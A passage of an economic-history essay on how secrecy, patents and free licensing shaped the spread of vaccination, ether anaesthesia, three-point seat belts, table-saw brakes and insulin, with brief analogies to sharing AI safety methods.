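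The witnesses were arguing for a generous grant, and they probably overestimated how long secrecy would have lasted. Every newly vaccinated patient carried cowpox matter on the arm, and a rival needed only one such patient to start vaccinating. The physician Farquhar recalled that when a colleague first told him of the discovery, he said that once the secret was out "every practitioner would get hold of it".

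Parliament awarded Jenner £10,000 in 1802 and a further £20,000 in 1807. The committee could judge the discovery's value by questioning people who had already vaccinated thousands, so Arrow's paradox did not arise. But Jenner had given up his bargaining position and depended on Parliament's goodwill. The committee found that by 1802 he had lost money on the discovery.

To vaccinate, practitioners needed cowpox matter as well as a published method. Pearson, a physician who disputed how much credit Jenner deserved, testified that almost nobody could try the method in 1798 because they had no matter. In *The Evidence Relative to Dr. Jenner's Petition* (1802), he describes a cowpox outbreak in two London cow-stables in January 1799. He and a colleague, Woodville, collected matter from the cows and inoculated about 300 people in three months. Pearson also posted thread soaked in the matter to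 more than 200 practitioners. By the end of the year, he counted about 4,000 vaccinations by himself, Woodville and their correspondents.

By 1802 practitioners were vaccinating in Paris, Malta, Germany, Turkey, New York and Philadelphia. The witnesses' totals for people vaccinated ranged from 60,000 to two million, too widely to give a reliable rate of spread. Quality also varied. Some practitioners took matter too late in the infection, and some used matter from London's smallpox hospital that gave patients smallpox-like eruptions. But open publication let others correct Jenner. Pearson reported that young infants could safely be vaccinated and that the caustic dressings Jenner recommended were unnecessary.

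Lettsom estimated that smallpox killed 36,000 people a year in Great Britain and Ireland. He got this figure by applying his estimate for London to the whole population. If Jenner had kept vaccination secret for four years, and open publication would have saved an extra tenth of these people each year, secrecy would have led to roughly 14,400 more deaths (36,000 × 0.10 × 4). The extra tenth is an assumption, and it is too high for the first year because cowpox matter was in short supply.

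### Ether and the failure of Morton's patent

William Morton, a Boston dentist, tried both secrecy and a patent within a few weeks. On 30 September 1846 he had a patient inhale the vapour of ether, a common chemical, and pulled his tooth painlessly. He consulted a patent solicitor the next day. On 16 October he gave the vapour to a surgical patient at Massachusetts General Hospital, before an audience of doctors, without telling them what it was. According to Neatorama's *The Surprising Story of the First Use of Ether in Surgery* (2019), he disguised the liquid with colouring and scents and called it "Letheon", but others quickly identified it.

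In early November the surgeon Hayward took over the hospital's surgical department and refused to let patients inhale Morton's preparation unless Morton told all the surgeons what it was and they were satisfied that it was safe. Morton told them on 6 November, three weeks after his demonstration, and gave the hospital permission to use it. The source for this episode is *Anesthetics. Brief of Points and Proofs in Support of Petitions* (1864), a pamphlet written to win Morton a payment from Congress, but the episode does not flatter him, so it was probably not invented. As a buyer responsible for patients' safety, the hospital had a reason to demand disclosure regardless of price.

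The patent, issued on 12 November, was supposed to protect Morton once the secret was out. According to Pilgrim Hall Museum's *The Ether War*, he planned to keep 65 percent of the revenue and give 25 percent to his solicitor and 10 percent to Charles Jackson, a chemist who claimed the discovery as his own. Jackson had at first feared that the state medical society would expel him for profiting from a secret remedy. A colleague persuaded him that a patented remedy was not secret, since anyone could read the patent.

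News of ether crossed the Atlantic faster than Morton could sell licences. A Boston surgeon wrote to a friend in London on 28 November. A London dentist used ether on 19 December, and two days later the surgeon Robert Liston amputated a leg under ether. By mid-January a Paris surgeon had reported four operations. Some early attempts in London and Paris failed because of poor inhalers, so the news did not convey everything a surgeon needed. By about March 1847, surgeons in Boston were using a simple sponge, which spoiled the market for the apparatus Morton had ordered by the thousand.

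American practitioners widely ignored the patent. Ether was easy to buy and could be given with just a sponge, and Morton would have had to find and sue infringers one at a time. In 1864 his supporters were still asking Congress to pay him for the Army and Navy's use of anaesthetics. Morton had rival claimants, including Jackson and the dentist Horace Wells, whereas the committee on Jenner's petition had found the evidence for Jenner's claim decisive. Congress never paid Morton, and his supporters wrote that the discovery had ruined him financially.

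Although the restriction failed, not every patient benefited. Some doctors thought that pain was useful or that ether was dangerous, and a year after the discovery the Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia had still not used ether. Ether's immediate benefit was pain relief, but its effect on deaths is harder to establish.

### How long a secret survives use

Arrow wrote that using information productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part". How long these secrets lasted depended largely on how much their use revealed.

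| Method | What an observer could learn | Time before outsiders had the method |
|---|---|---|
| Forceps | Little, because the family hid the blades | More than a century |
| Suttons' inoculation | The puncture, the cool recovery and the effects of mercury | About four years from Daniel's start in business |
| Ether | A familiar chemical, thinly disguised | Three weeks from the hospital demonstration |

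Secrecy restricts an invention only until others can copy it from seeing it used. For AI, a similar question is how soon rivals can match a new model. Secrecy is also harder to keep when more people can observe the invention. The Chamberlens served a few households, while the Suttons treated thousands of people and trained partners, so their method became known as their business grew. A patent holder can disclose the invention but must be able to catch copiers, which Morton could not do.

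### Setting the price by auction

A patent lets buyers inspect an invention before paying, but a government buying the rights still has to decide what the invention is worth. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) describes two early purchases in which politicians set the price. Louis Daguerre could not find a private buyer for the instructions to his photographic process at 200,000 francs. In 1839 the French government bought the rights for pensions of 6,000 francs a year to him and 4,000 to his partner, and made the process free everywhere except England. Within months his manual had appeared in a dozen languages. South Carolina agreed in 1802 to buy Eli Whitney's rights to the cotton gin, which he had invented, for $50,000. It stopped paying the next year, sued to recover what it had already paid and had him arrested, before a later legislature relented.

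Kremer concluded that governments were more likely to underpay inventors than to overpay them, and he designed an auction to take the price out of officials' hands. It works as follows:

1. An inventor who wants to sell puts the patent up for auction, and other firms submit sealed bids.
2. The government uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a private owner.
3. It offers the inventor that amount multiplied by a fixed markup, and the inventor may refuse.
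4. If the inventor accepts, a lottery decides what happens to the patent. Usually the government makes it free to all. Occasionally the highest bidder has to buy it, at the second-highest bid.

The lottery gives firms a reason to bid honestly, since any of them might have to pay. The markup is there because an invention is worth more to society than to its owner. Kremer judged from earlier studies that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm that does it. Adding the gain from lower prices raised the ratio to 2.5, and adding the money wasted on copying rivals' products raised it to about 3.3. He generally used a cautious markup of two.

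The markup also prevents the auction from collapsing. Suppose firms believe that a drug patent is worth between $50 million and $150 million, with every value equally likely, and only the inventor knows the true figure. If the government offered no markup and a firm bid $100 million, the inventor would sell only if the patent was worth less than that, and such patents are worth $75 million on average. Firms would therefore lower their bids, which would drive away more of the good patents, until bids fell to $50 million and nobody sold. With a markup of two, firms can bid $100 million, the average value. The government then offers $200 million, more than the patent could be worth to its owner, so every inventor sells. If the government resells one patent in ten to a bidder for $100 million, its average net cost is $190 million per patent.

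Collusion is the most serious weakness. In the same example, suppose the patent is worth $100 million and the inventor persuades three firms to bid $150 million each. The government's offer rises from $200 million to $300 million. The winning firm has a one-in-ten chance of having to buy the patent at a $50 million loss, so its expected loss is $5 million, which the inventor can easily cover with a bribe. Kremer would base the offer on the third-highest bid, so that an inventor has to corrupt three firms instead of one. He would also let officials force suspected cheats to buy at the price they bid, and would cap payments according to the drug's sales. But inventors can inflate sales too, a problem that *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* includes in its model of payments based on market results.

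Another objection is that once a drug is free to all, firms have little reason to pay for trials of new uses. A free invention may also displace a better one that is still under patent. Kremer thought this might have happened when Daguerre's process beat a rival English method whose inventor charged high fees. The auction also needs several firms that can make the product, so it suits simple pills better than drugs that require specialised factories. Kremer proposed that a private foundation first try it on a small scale, to find out whether inventors would sell and whether bids far exceeded the drugs' later profits.

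## Safety devices built into products: the seat belt and the table-saw brake

Volvo, the Swedish car maker, says it let every competitor copy the three-point seat belt for free. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the belt in 1958. By contrast, the inventors of a table-saw brake, which stops the blade when it touches skin, patented their device, sold it on their own saws and took legal action against rivals that offered something similar.

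Selling either device revealed how it worked, so its design could not be kept secret. A seat belt protects only people who put it on, while the saw brake works without any action by the user. This difference greatly affects how much harm a patent can cause.

### What Bohlin changed

Seat belts were more than fifty years old when Bohlin joined Volvo. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history from the German patent office (DPMA), traces the first patent to a Frenchman, Gustave-Désiré Leveau, in 1903. Most belts of the 1950s had two anchor points. A lap belt crossed the hips and left the head and chest free to fly forward. A diagonal belt crossed the chest, but the wearer could slide out under it, and its buckle sat at rib height, where it could injure the organs beneath.

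The diagonal belt common in Sweden came from Vattenfall, the state power company, which wanted to reduce road accidents among its staff. When Vattenfall asked car makers for belts, they showed little interest, arguing that belts would frighten motorists. Two Vattenfall engineers therefore designed one and tested it on dummies in cars dropped from a crane. Their belt remained the standard in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s.

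Belts with three anchor points existed before Bohlin's. According to a 2009 press release from Volvo Cars, the straps of the Griswold belt formed a Y, while Bohlin's formed a V, with one strap across the pelvis, another across the chest, and both running down to a low anchor point beside the seat. Bohlin's belt stayed in position under load and pressed on the pelvis and ribcage, and the wearer could fasten it with one hand. Volvo describes the design as "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation".

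The Swedish patent application dates from 29 August 1958. Bohlin applied in the United States a year later and received the patent in July 1962. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* calls his belt the first practical three-point design, though others came before it. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office was unsure whether the belt was new, because another three-point belt already existed.

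Another Swedish firm, Bröderna Ottosson, had applied for a three-point belt patent in 1957 and received it in 1961. Autoliv's company history, *Why not to wear a seatbelt?*, says the firm lost the patent in 1965, when a competitor that later became Autoliv showed that Saab's rally cars had used such belts before the application. The history also says that Volvo did not come up with the concept. Vattenfall says Volvo's belt was based on Vattenfall's research. *The Seat Belt* (Andreasson and Baeckstroem, 2000), a history published by Vattenfall, adds that the company's work had included a three-point belt and that it left further development to industry in 1959.

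Autoliv and Vattenfall both have reasons to play down Volvo's part, but the evidence of the rally cars and the Ottosson application is hard to dismiss. Several Swedish groups were working on much the same idea, so a good three-point belt would probably have appeared within a few years without Bohlin. Volvo could give away only its own rights, and between 1961 and 1965 a Swedish belt maker also had to consider the Ottosson patent.

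### Whether Volvo gave the patent away

Volvo's 2009 release says the company "immediately" made the patent available to all car makers. Another version of the anniversary material, which the Volvo Owners Club reproduces, calls it an "open patent" that anyone could use free of charge. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* describes the company as "waiving its patent rights". These phrases could describe different legal acts, because an owner who grants a free licence keeps the patent and can set conditions on its use, which is no longer possible after waiving the rights.

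The date is uncertain too. *Nils Bohlin*, a biography from the Lemelson-MIT programme for inventors, places the decision to share the design around 1963, when Volvo was fitting the belts to the front seats of all its cars. That would mean Volvo kept the design to itself for about four years after first selling it. Volvo is often said to have thought the belt worth more as a free life-saving tool than as a source of profit. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced that wording to a 2013 retrospective, not to anything Volvo's executives said in 1959.

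None of these accounts cites a licence, a royalty record or an announcement from the time. Web searches in English and Swedish found none either, though newspaper or company archives may hold one. The free licence is plausible, and there is no sign that any rival paid for the belt, but the evidence for it is Volvo's own account, which was given decades later and reflects well on the company.

### Fitting belts and wearing them

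Letting other carmakers copy the belt did not ensure that they installed it or that people wore it. Volvo's first customers were sceptical of the new belt because they had found two-point belts awkward and not very protective. Similarly, AI developers may not adopt another developer's safety method just because it has been published.

By 1961, according to DPMA, more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden already had safety belts. This figure is weak evidence of the spread of Bohlin's design, since many of those belts must have been Vattenfall's diagonal type. It is even weaker evidence of how many people wore belts. The National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*, an American history of efforts to promote belt use, reports that 36 percent of Swedes wore them in 1974, after three years of publicity and incentives. No other publicity campaign of the period had a better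 documented result.

American car makers began installing seat belts in the late 1950s, and federal rules required them in new vehicles from 1968. In 1979 only about 11 percent of drivers wore them. A car industry group had recently spent nearly $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan, which raised belt use by four or five percentage points. Some 1974 models would not start until the driver buckled up. Belt use in those cars reached 60 percent or more, but drivers hated the device, and Congress repealed the rule behind it within the year.

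Legal requirements had much larger effects:

| Place | What changed | Wearing before | Wearing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | State laws requiring people to wear belts, from 1970 | Just over 20% | About 75% |
| United States | Laws in 31 states, 1984 to 1987 | 14% | 42% |
| West Germany | A fine of 40 marks, from August 1984 | About 60% | Over 90% |

In Germany, the seat-belt law and its enforcement came at different times. New cars had to have belts from 1974 and people had to wear them from 1976, but for eight years there was no penalty for not doing so. Critics called the duty an infringement of personal freedom or doubted that belts worked. When Germany introduced a fine, most of the remaining non-wearers started wearing belts.

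New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts in 1984. Car makers paid for much of the campaign that followed in other states, because they would not have to install automatic restraints such as air bags if enough states passed such laws to cover two-thirds of the population. Most of the new laws let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, which weakened them. Belt use stayed lower in states with these weaker laws for decades. NHTSA's *Seat Belts*, a page from the federal road safety agency, gives wearing rates above 92 percent in states where police may stop a driver just for not wearing a belt and 83 percent elsewhere.

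### How many lives belts have saved

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated for NHTSA that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved 115 American lives in 1960, when few people wore lap belts, and 27,621 in 2012. The estimated total from 1960 through 2012 is 613,501. NHTSA credits seat belts with saving 329,715 of these lives, or 54 percent.

Since 1975 the agency has recorded every fatal crash in the country, including what equipment the vehicle had and whether the victim wore a belt. It has also measured how much each technology lowers the risk of death. Kahane started with the recorded deaths and used these measurements to calculate how many more people would have died if the technologies had been removed from each vehicle, newest first.

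In his example, 381 belted drivers die in frontal collisions with another vehicle, in cars with air bags and steering columns built to give way. Air bags cut the risk by 25.3 percent for belted drivers, so without them about 510 drivers would die. Belts cut the risk by 42 percent, so if the drivers also had no belts, the number would rise to 879. With rigid steering columns as well, it would reach 1,000. The three technologies together save 619 drivers, and belts account for 369 of them.

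Removing the technologies in another order would leave the total at 619 but divide it differently, so the number for belts depends partly on a convention. For 2012 this method credits belts with 15,485 lives, while NHTSA's official figure is 12,174 because it counts only the additional people who would have died in the same cars if nobody had buckled up. The cumulative 329,715 would also be smaller on that basis. It includes lap belts and automatic belts as well as Bohlin's type, and its estimates for years before 1975 are extrapolated from the model because the crash records do not go back that far.

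The effect of wearing rates is easier to see in a simpler calculation. Lemelson-MIT cites an NHTSA estimate that three-point belts reduce the risk of dying in a crash by at least 45 percent. If everyone faces the same risk, the share of potential deaths that belts prevent is the reduction in risk multiplied by the share of people who wear them:

- At 60 percent wearing, 0.45 × 0.60 = 27 percent.
- At 90 percent wearing, 0.45 × 0.90 = 40.5 percent.

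Of 1,000 people who would die if nobody wore a belt, 730 would die at the lower rate of belt use and 595 at the higher one. A change like the one Germany made in 1984 would save 135 people in this example without altering the cars.

The assumption of equal risk is unlikely to be true, because people who refuse belts may also drink more or drive faster. Suppose that at 60 percent wearing, people without belts are twice as likely as the others to have a potentially fatal crash. Belt wearers then account for only 43 percent of potential deaths, and belts prevent 19 percent of all potential deaths, compared with 27 percent under equal risk. If a fine persuades three-quarters of the remaining people, chosen at random, the share prevented rises to almost 39 percent. The fine therefore saves 193 people per 1,000 potential deaths, compared with 135 under equal risk, because the people it persuades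 are more likely to crash.

The American record fits the view that the main obstacle was getting people to wear seat belts. Kahane's estimate of lives saved per year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988, the steepest increase in the period. He attributes it to state laws that led millions of people to fasten belts that had been in their vehicles for years.

### What a closed patent would have cost

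Volvo Cars states that over one million people have survived because it waived its patent rights. Volvo is crediting the waiver with the belt's entire effect, which would be correct only if, without the waiver, no other company would ever have sold a three-point belt or paid Volvo a royalty for one.

American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so Volvo could have kept other car makers from using Bohlin's design until July 1979. Kahane's annual figures for 1960 to 1979 add up to 32,673 lives saved, about 5 percent of the total through 2012. Belts account for only some of those lives, and three-point belts for fewer still. Because nine in ten drivers did not wear the belt, restricting its use by other car makers would have caused few American deaths during the patent's term.

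The seat-belt laws of the mid-1980s worked so fast because cars already had three-point belts. If other manufacturers had begun fitting them only when the patent expired in 1979, many cars on the road in 1984 would still have had the older kinds, and the new laws would have saved fewer people until those cars were replaced. Australia, where most people were wearing belts well before 1979, would have lost more lives while the patent was still in force.

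A closed patent might also have delayed regulation. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which Lemelson-MIT credits with helping to persuade American regulators and several other governments to require three-point belts in front seats. If the patent had been exclusive, requiring the belt would have meant ordering every other car maker to buy from, or negotiate with, one Swedish competitor, so governments might have settled for a different belt. Nobody can say how long the delay would have been, but Volvo's decision could have saved many people by avoiding it. The history of the table-saw brake suggests that the risk of such a delay was realistic.

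### A brake for table saws

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes the wood into it by hand. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule from the American consumer product safety regulator, estimates that contact with the blade sent about 30,000 people to emergency departments in a typical year between 2010 and 2021. A closer study of 2017 found that 96 percent of the injuries were to fingers and about one in ten was an amputation. Adler's *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (2017) uses a broader count of 54,850 injuries treated in any medical setting each year and puts their cost at $4.06 billion, including pain and suffering. The formula for lives lost applies here, with injuries in place of deaths.

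Steve Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, invented the brake in 1999. The saw applies a small voltage to the blade, and the current changes when a finger touches it. The saw then jams a piece of aluminium into the blade, stopping it in under five milliseconds. The user gets a small cut. Gass tested the prototype on hot dogs and then on his own finger.

Gass and two colleagues spent several years trying to license the brake to established saw makers, without success. In April 2003 they petitioned CPSC to require this kind of protection on all table saws, and from 2004 their company, SawStop, sold its own saws. In judging the patents, it matters that the inventors kept the technology to themselves only after rivals had turned down a licence. Adler's account of the talks does not include the terms, so it leaves open whether the asking price was reasonable.

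### The manufacturers' answer

The rest of the industry argued that better guards were enough. Since 2010 its voluntary standard has required a guard that covers the blade and a riving knife, a metal plate behind the blade that stops the wood from pinching and jumping. CPSC's 2017 study found weak evidence that saws with the new guards were less dangerous. But the agency found no statistically significant change in injuries from 2010 to 2021, even as the new guards steadily replaced the old ones.

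Like seat belts, the guards protect people only when they are used. Users have to take them off for certain cuts, and some remove them to see the blade better. The manufacturers' own trade group, the Power Tool Institute, analysed 299 accidents and found that 35 percent involved saws with the new guards. In more than half of those cases, the user had removed the guard before the accident. A brake inside the machine avoids this problem, so the protection it provides depends almost entirely on how many saws have one.

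In 2015 and 2016 Underwriters Laboratories, which writes the voluntary standard, held votes on requiring saws to limit a cut to 4 millimetres. Both votes failed, although CPSC's staff supported the change each time. Adler writes that industry participants voted it down overwhelmingly.

One manufacturer, Bosch, did build a saw with a brake, called the REAXX. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. In January 2017 the commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and banned the saw from import and sale. CPSC had tested both machines eleven times with a probe that stands in for a finger. SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe, and Bosch's cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres. The patents had therefore removed a saw from the market that protected fingers about as well as SawStop's.

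### The rule and the conditional offer

In 2017, and again in revised form in 2023, CPSC proposed to require that a table saw cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe approaching at one metre per second. The agency expected the 2023 version to prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year, with annual net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, a statement supporting the proposal, quotes only the top of that range. But it fairly points out that the estimate already allowed for the patents, by assuming that manufacturers would struggle to obtain licences or have to invent something new.

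Commissioner Peter Feldman voted against it. In a dissent that CPSC published with the record of the vote, he noted that the company behind the original petition held more than 100 related patents and that nobody knew on what terms it would license them, "if at all". He wrote that the agency risked creating a monopoly. In his letter to the company, which CPSC (2023) also published, he cited the staff's view that the rule could add more than $1,000 to the cost of a saw. Bench saws, the small portable type that makes up 79 percent of sales, start at $129.

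SawStop, by then owned by the German firm TTS Tooltechnic Systems, responded in February 2024 by promising to dedicate one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public on the day the rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had named this patent as their key obstacle to selling safer saws. Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public* reports his broader argument to the commission that the company had been ahead of its competitors and had a right to profit from that. Some commissioners accused the owners of "rent-seeking", or hoping to earn money from a regulation rather than from a better product.

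Unlike Volvo's reported free licence, this offer depended on a law that would require every competitor to fit a brake. It also left SawStop's other patents in place. A second rival technology, from the Felder Group, detects a hand before it reaches the blade and pulls the blade below the table. Felder sells it as an option on its most expensive sliding saw. In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder for infringing three other patents. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, responded that Howard had told the commission "We are not a gatekeeper" and that the lawsuit showed otherwise. They opposed the rule, but the suit is hard to reconcile with the impression that opening one patent would free competitors to sell their own safety systems.

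The rule never took effect. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, recommended rolling the proposal back, and that the National Consumers League objected. CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, and any future action would need a new one (Federal Register, 2025). Its announcement quoted Feldman, by then acting chairman, objecting to rules that reduce consumer choice or give "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". CPSC was still removing old regulations in September 2026 (CPSC, 2026). Without the rule, American saw makers have no federal duty to fit a brake, and SawStop has no obligation to open the patent.

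### Patents, price and the law

The patents were clearly an obstacle for Bosch, which had a finished product. The evidence is mixed for the rest of the industry. These companies declined a licence before SawStop had sold any saws, and voted against a standard that named no particular technology. The patents may partly explain their reluctance, since a company has little reason to vote for a standard it would need a competitor's permission to meet. If SawStop had opened all its patents in 2017, at least one more maker could have kept selling braked saws, but the cheapest saws would probably still have had no brake.

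The two devices also differ in cost. A belt is a small part of the price of a car, whereas the extra $1,000 for a brake would multiply the price of the cheapest saw almost ninefold. The brake might still be worth the money. Adler's $4.06 billion is the cost of injuries in 2015, when CPSC estimates that Americans had 8.27 million table saws in use, which works out to about $490 per saw per year. The agency's staff expected the brake to prevent or reduce 70 to 90 percent of blade-contact injuries. If it prevented all of those injuries entirely, a brake would save between $340 and $440 a year and recover the $1,000 in about two to three years.

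This average covers users with very different risks. Someone who uses a cheap saw a few weekends a year faces much less danger than a carpenter who uses one all day, and might reasonably refuse to pay for a brake. Most of the savings are avoided pain and suffering, which buyers can easily underrate. Adler argued that buyers underestimate the risk of injury, and that other people bear roughly $1 billion a year of the cost through insurance premiums and taxes. His opponents replied that anyone who wants a brake can already buy one. Volvo's customers had a similar choice in the early 1960s, and the American experience with belts suggests that most people given the choice will not protect themselves, even when the device is already in the car and costs nothing to use.

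Governments needed laws to make car makers install seat belts and further laws to make drivers wear them. A law for manufacturers would have been enough for the saw brake, but the patents made that kind of law the hardest to pass. A patent buyout of the kind Kremer proposed would have answered Feldman's objection, because every manufacturer could then have complied without SawStop's consent. CPSC tried a cheaper solution, writing the rule as a limit on the depth of the cut so that companies could use any technology that passed the test. That allows competition only if another company can pass the test without infringing SawStop's patents, and the suit against Felder put that in doubt.

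## Patents held for quality control, and medicines left unpatented: insulin, penicillin and polio vaccine

SawStop used its patents to stop competitors from selling similar saws. In the 1920s, the University of Toronto used its insulin patents to decide which companies were fit to make the drug, and licensed several of them to compete. Two decades later, the Oxford scientists who turned penicillin into a medicine did not patent it, and neither Jonas Salk nor Albert Sabin patented the polio vaccines they developed, which became the two main ones. Badly made insulin or polio vaccine could kill, so somebody needed the power to stop a bad batch. Toronto got that power from its patents, while the American government already had it by law when polio vaccine went on sale but did not use it well enough.

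### Why Toronto patented insulin

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body use sugar. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none of it, and without treatment they die, often within months. On 23 January 1922 doctors in Toronto injected Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old close to death, with an extract of cattle pancreas, and he recovered. Insulin's discoverers were Frederick Banting, a surgeon; Charles Best, a student; James Collip, a biochemist; and John Macleod, who headed the University of Toronto's physiology department.

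Doctors at the time considered it unethical to patent a medicine. When the German scientist Emil von Behring obtained an American patent on diphtheria antitoxin in 1898, a medical journal's notice, *A U. S. Patent on Antitoxin*, predicted that the patent would "cost the lives of many thousands of children". The Toronto group nevertheless proposed a patent in April 1922. In a letter quoted in the University of Toronto's *The Manufacture of Insulin*, they told the university's president that once they had published the method, anyone could make the extract, "but no one could secure a profitable monopoly".

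Publication alone would not have stopped a company from patenting a better method. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) quotes a similar warning from George Clowes, research director of the drug company Eli Lilly. He wrote that unless Toronto patented the product as well as the process, someone would find a different process and make insulin "without restriction". His argument was sound, although he wanted a licence and so had his own reasons to favour a strong patent.

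Toronto also wanted control because insulin was dangerous. An overdose could lower blood sugar enough to kill, early batches varied in strength, and no North American government had an effective system for checking drugs before sale. The university borrowed its approach from the University of Minnesota, which held the patent on the thyroid hormone thyroxine and used it to control the manufacturer's price and advertising. But Minnesota had given one company an exclusive licence, and Toronto wanted several manufacturers.

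Banting at first refused to put his name on a patent, but he agreed because leaving out a main inventor could have made an American patent invalid. In January 1923 he, Best and Collip transferred their rights for a dollar each to the University of Toronto, which charged manufacturers a royalty of 5 percent of sales. According to Badertscher and Rutty (2020), in *Insulin at 100*, the royalties came to C$8 million by 1956 and paid for medical research.

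According to *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*, the American patent office rejected Toronto's first insulin application because a German, Georg Zülzer, had patented a pancreatic extract in 1912. Zülzer's extract was too toxic for continued use. Toronto therefore defined its product by its effects, as an extract that relieved the symptoms of diabetes and was pure enough to inject repeatedly. The patent, issued in October 1923, covered every insulin preparation then in use.

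### Eli Lilly's year alone

Making insulin required know-how that a patent could not supply. In the spring of 1922 Collip found that his method failed in large batches, and Toronto ran out of insulin before the team worked out the process again. On 30 May the university gave Lilly exclusive rights for one year in the United States and much of Latin America, reasoning that one partner would solve the production problem faster than several. Lilly set aside $250,000, about 6 percent of its capital, and agreed to supply insulin free for trials and then sell it at cost during the experimental year.

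By the end of August Lilly had delivered more than twice the insulin it had promised, but in September its insulin was impure and caused side effects. That autumn a Lilly chemist, George Walden, found that at a certain acidity insulin settled out of the solution and left most of the impurities behind. He described the insulin made this way as ten to a hundred times purer than the best earlier product.

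Lilly released insulin for general prescription on 15 October 1923, 21 months after Thompson's successful injection. The Encyclopedia of Indianapolis reports that demand exceeded supply until spring 1923, and that Lilly had sold almost 60 million units by the end of the year. At 40 units a day, a typical modern dose, that would be enough to treat about 4,100 people for a year. Badertscher and Rutty write that supply comfortably met demand from diabetes specialists by the end of 1922, but those specialists treated only some of the people who needed insulin.

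For most of 1922 the main obstacle was production, so open licensing would probably have saved few people. Lilly bought 208,000 pounds of pancreas in 1923, from over a million animals. *The insulin market reaches 100* (Beran, Gale and Yudkin, 2022) puts the yield of Collip's method at 15 to 40 units per kilogram. At that rate, the same pancreas would have produced less than 4 million units. This estimate is rough, because the definition of a unit changed during these years, but rival makers using Collip's method would have added little. The exclusive licence could have done more harm once Walden's process worked. Lilly asked to keep it until January 1924 to "saturate" the market, but Toronto refused.

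### Batch tests and shared improvements

Lilly also applied for an American patent on Walden's process and on the purified insulin that the process produced. Its contract required it to hand over foreign patents on improvements, but not American ones. Toronto's lawyer warned that the claims would give Lilly an American monopoly, and the university backed a competing application from a St Louis researcher who had worked on the same principle.

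Lilly gave way, partly because a public fight with the discoverers of insulin would have damaged its reputation. From April 1923 every licensee had to assign its insulin patents to the university, which could let the others use them. According to Cassier and Sinding, Lilly suggested this patent pool because it had to share its own improvements and wanted its rivals to share theirs. Badertscher and Rutty say historians disagree about who proposed it. Lilly kept its lead despite the pool, because Clowes resisted passing on practical details that were not in the patent.

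The licences gave Toronto powers that drug regulators later acquired. An applicant had to describe its plant, its scientists and its source of pancreas, and the university rejected several that lacked equipment or experience. A licensee could not sell insulin until the university was satisfied with its testing, and Toronto's laboratory then checked samples from the batches. The university also approved advertisements and could dispute a price before a panel of three auditors. It knew what insulin cost to make because its Connaught Laboratories produced the drug. A developer that gives only approved users access to an AI model can impose similar conditions, although Toronto chose its licensees so that they would compete.

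Britain's Medical Research Council accepted the British patent rights on similar principles. By the spring of 1923 it had licensed six makers, and it tested every batch. But it objected to Toronto's royalty. In 1924 it offered to add a British process patent to the pool only if nobody charged for its use, arguing that patients would end up paying. Toronto answered that the royalty covered the cost of its tests, which it performed free, whereas British makers paid for theirs.

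Henry Dale, who had investigated insulin for the council, later cited Denmark as evidence that the patents had been necessary. Danish law did not allow a patent on insulin, and one profit-minded company there had hindered the local committee's efforts to control quality. This is a single case, reported by someone who had helped run the British system. Regulation could also control quality once it existed. In 1941 Congress required government testing of every batch of insulin, and the next year Lilly stopped sending samples to Toronto, whose basic patents had expired.

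Insulin became much cheaper despite the royalty. Lilly cut its price ten times between 1923 and 1936, and Beran and colleagues report that in the 1930s its insulin sold for 3.5 percent of the original price.

### How insulin became expensive again

Toronto's patents could not govern insulins that companies invented after the patents expired. In the 1980s manufacturers began using genetically engineered microbes to make human insulin. The new technology drove out smaller makers, and by the start of this century Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi had more than 96 percent of the world market. Companies can patent analogues, which are altered versions of human insulin that act faster or last longer, but not the human insulin molecule itself. Analogues typically cost about six times as much as human insulin. Beran and colleagues accept that some patients benefit from analogues but find no proven general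 advantage in controlling blood sugar.

*Patents and regulatory exclusivities on FDA-approved insulin products* (Olsen, Beall and colleagues, 2023) examined 56 products approved in the United States from 1986 to 2019. The median number of patents that manufacturers filed before a product's approval rose from zero in the first third of that period to 17 in the last third. For products that combined insulin with a device such as an injection pen, about 63 percent of the patents were on the device. The median expected period without direct competition was 16 years. American regulators approved Lantus, a long-acting insulin analogue, in 2000, but approved no competing product with the same active ingredient until December 2015.

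Patents explain only part of the rise in American insulin prices. A vial of Humalog, Lilly's fast-acting analogue, cost $21 in 1999 and $322 in 2019, although *A global perspective on the issue of access to insulin* notes that many analogue patents expired in 2015. Regulators could not approve ordinary generic insulin in those years, and middlemen between manufacturer and pharmacy took much of the profit. Walmart still sold older human insulin for $25 a vial, which was far less than analogues cost but several times the estimated production cost of $2.28 to $3.37.

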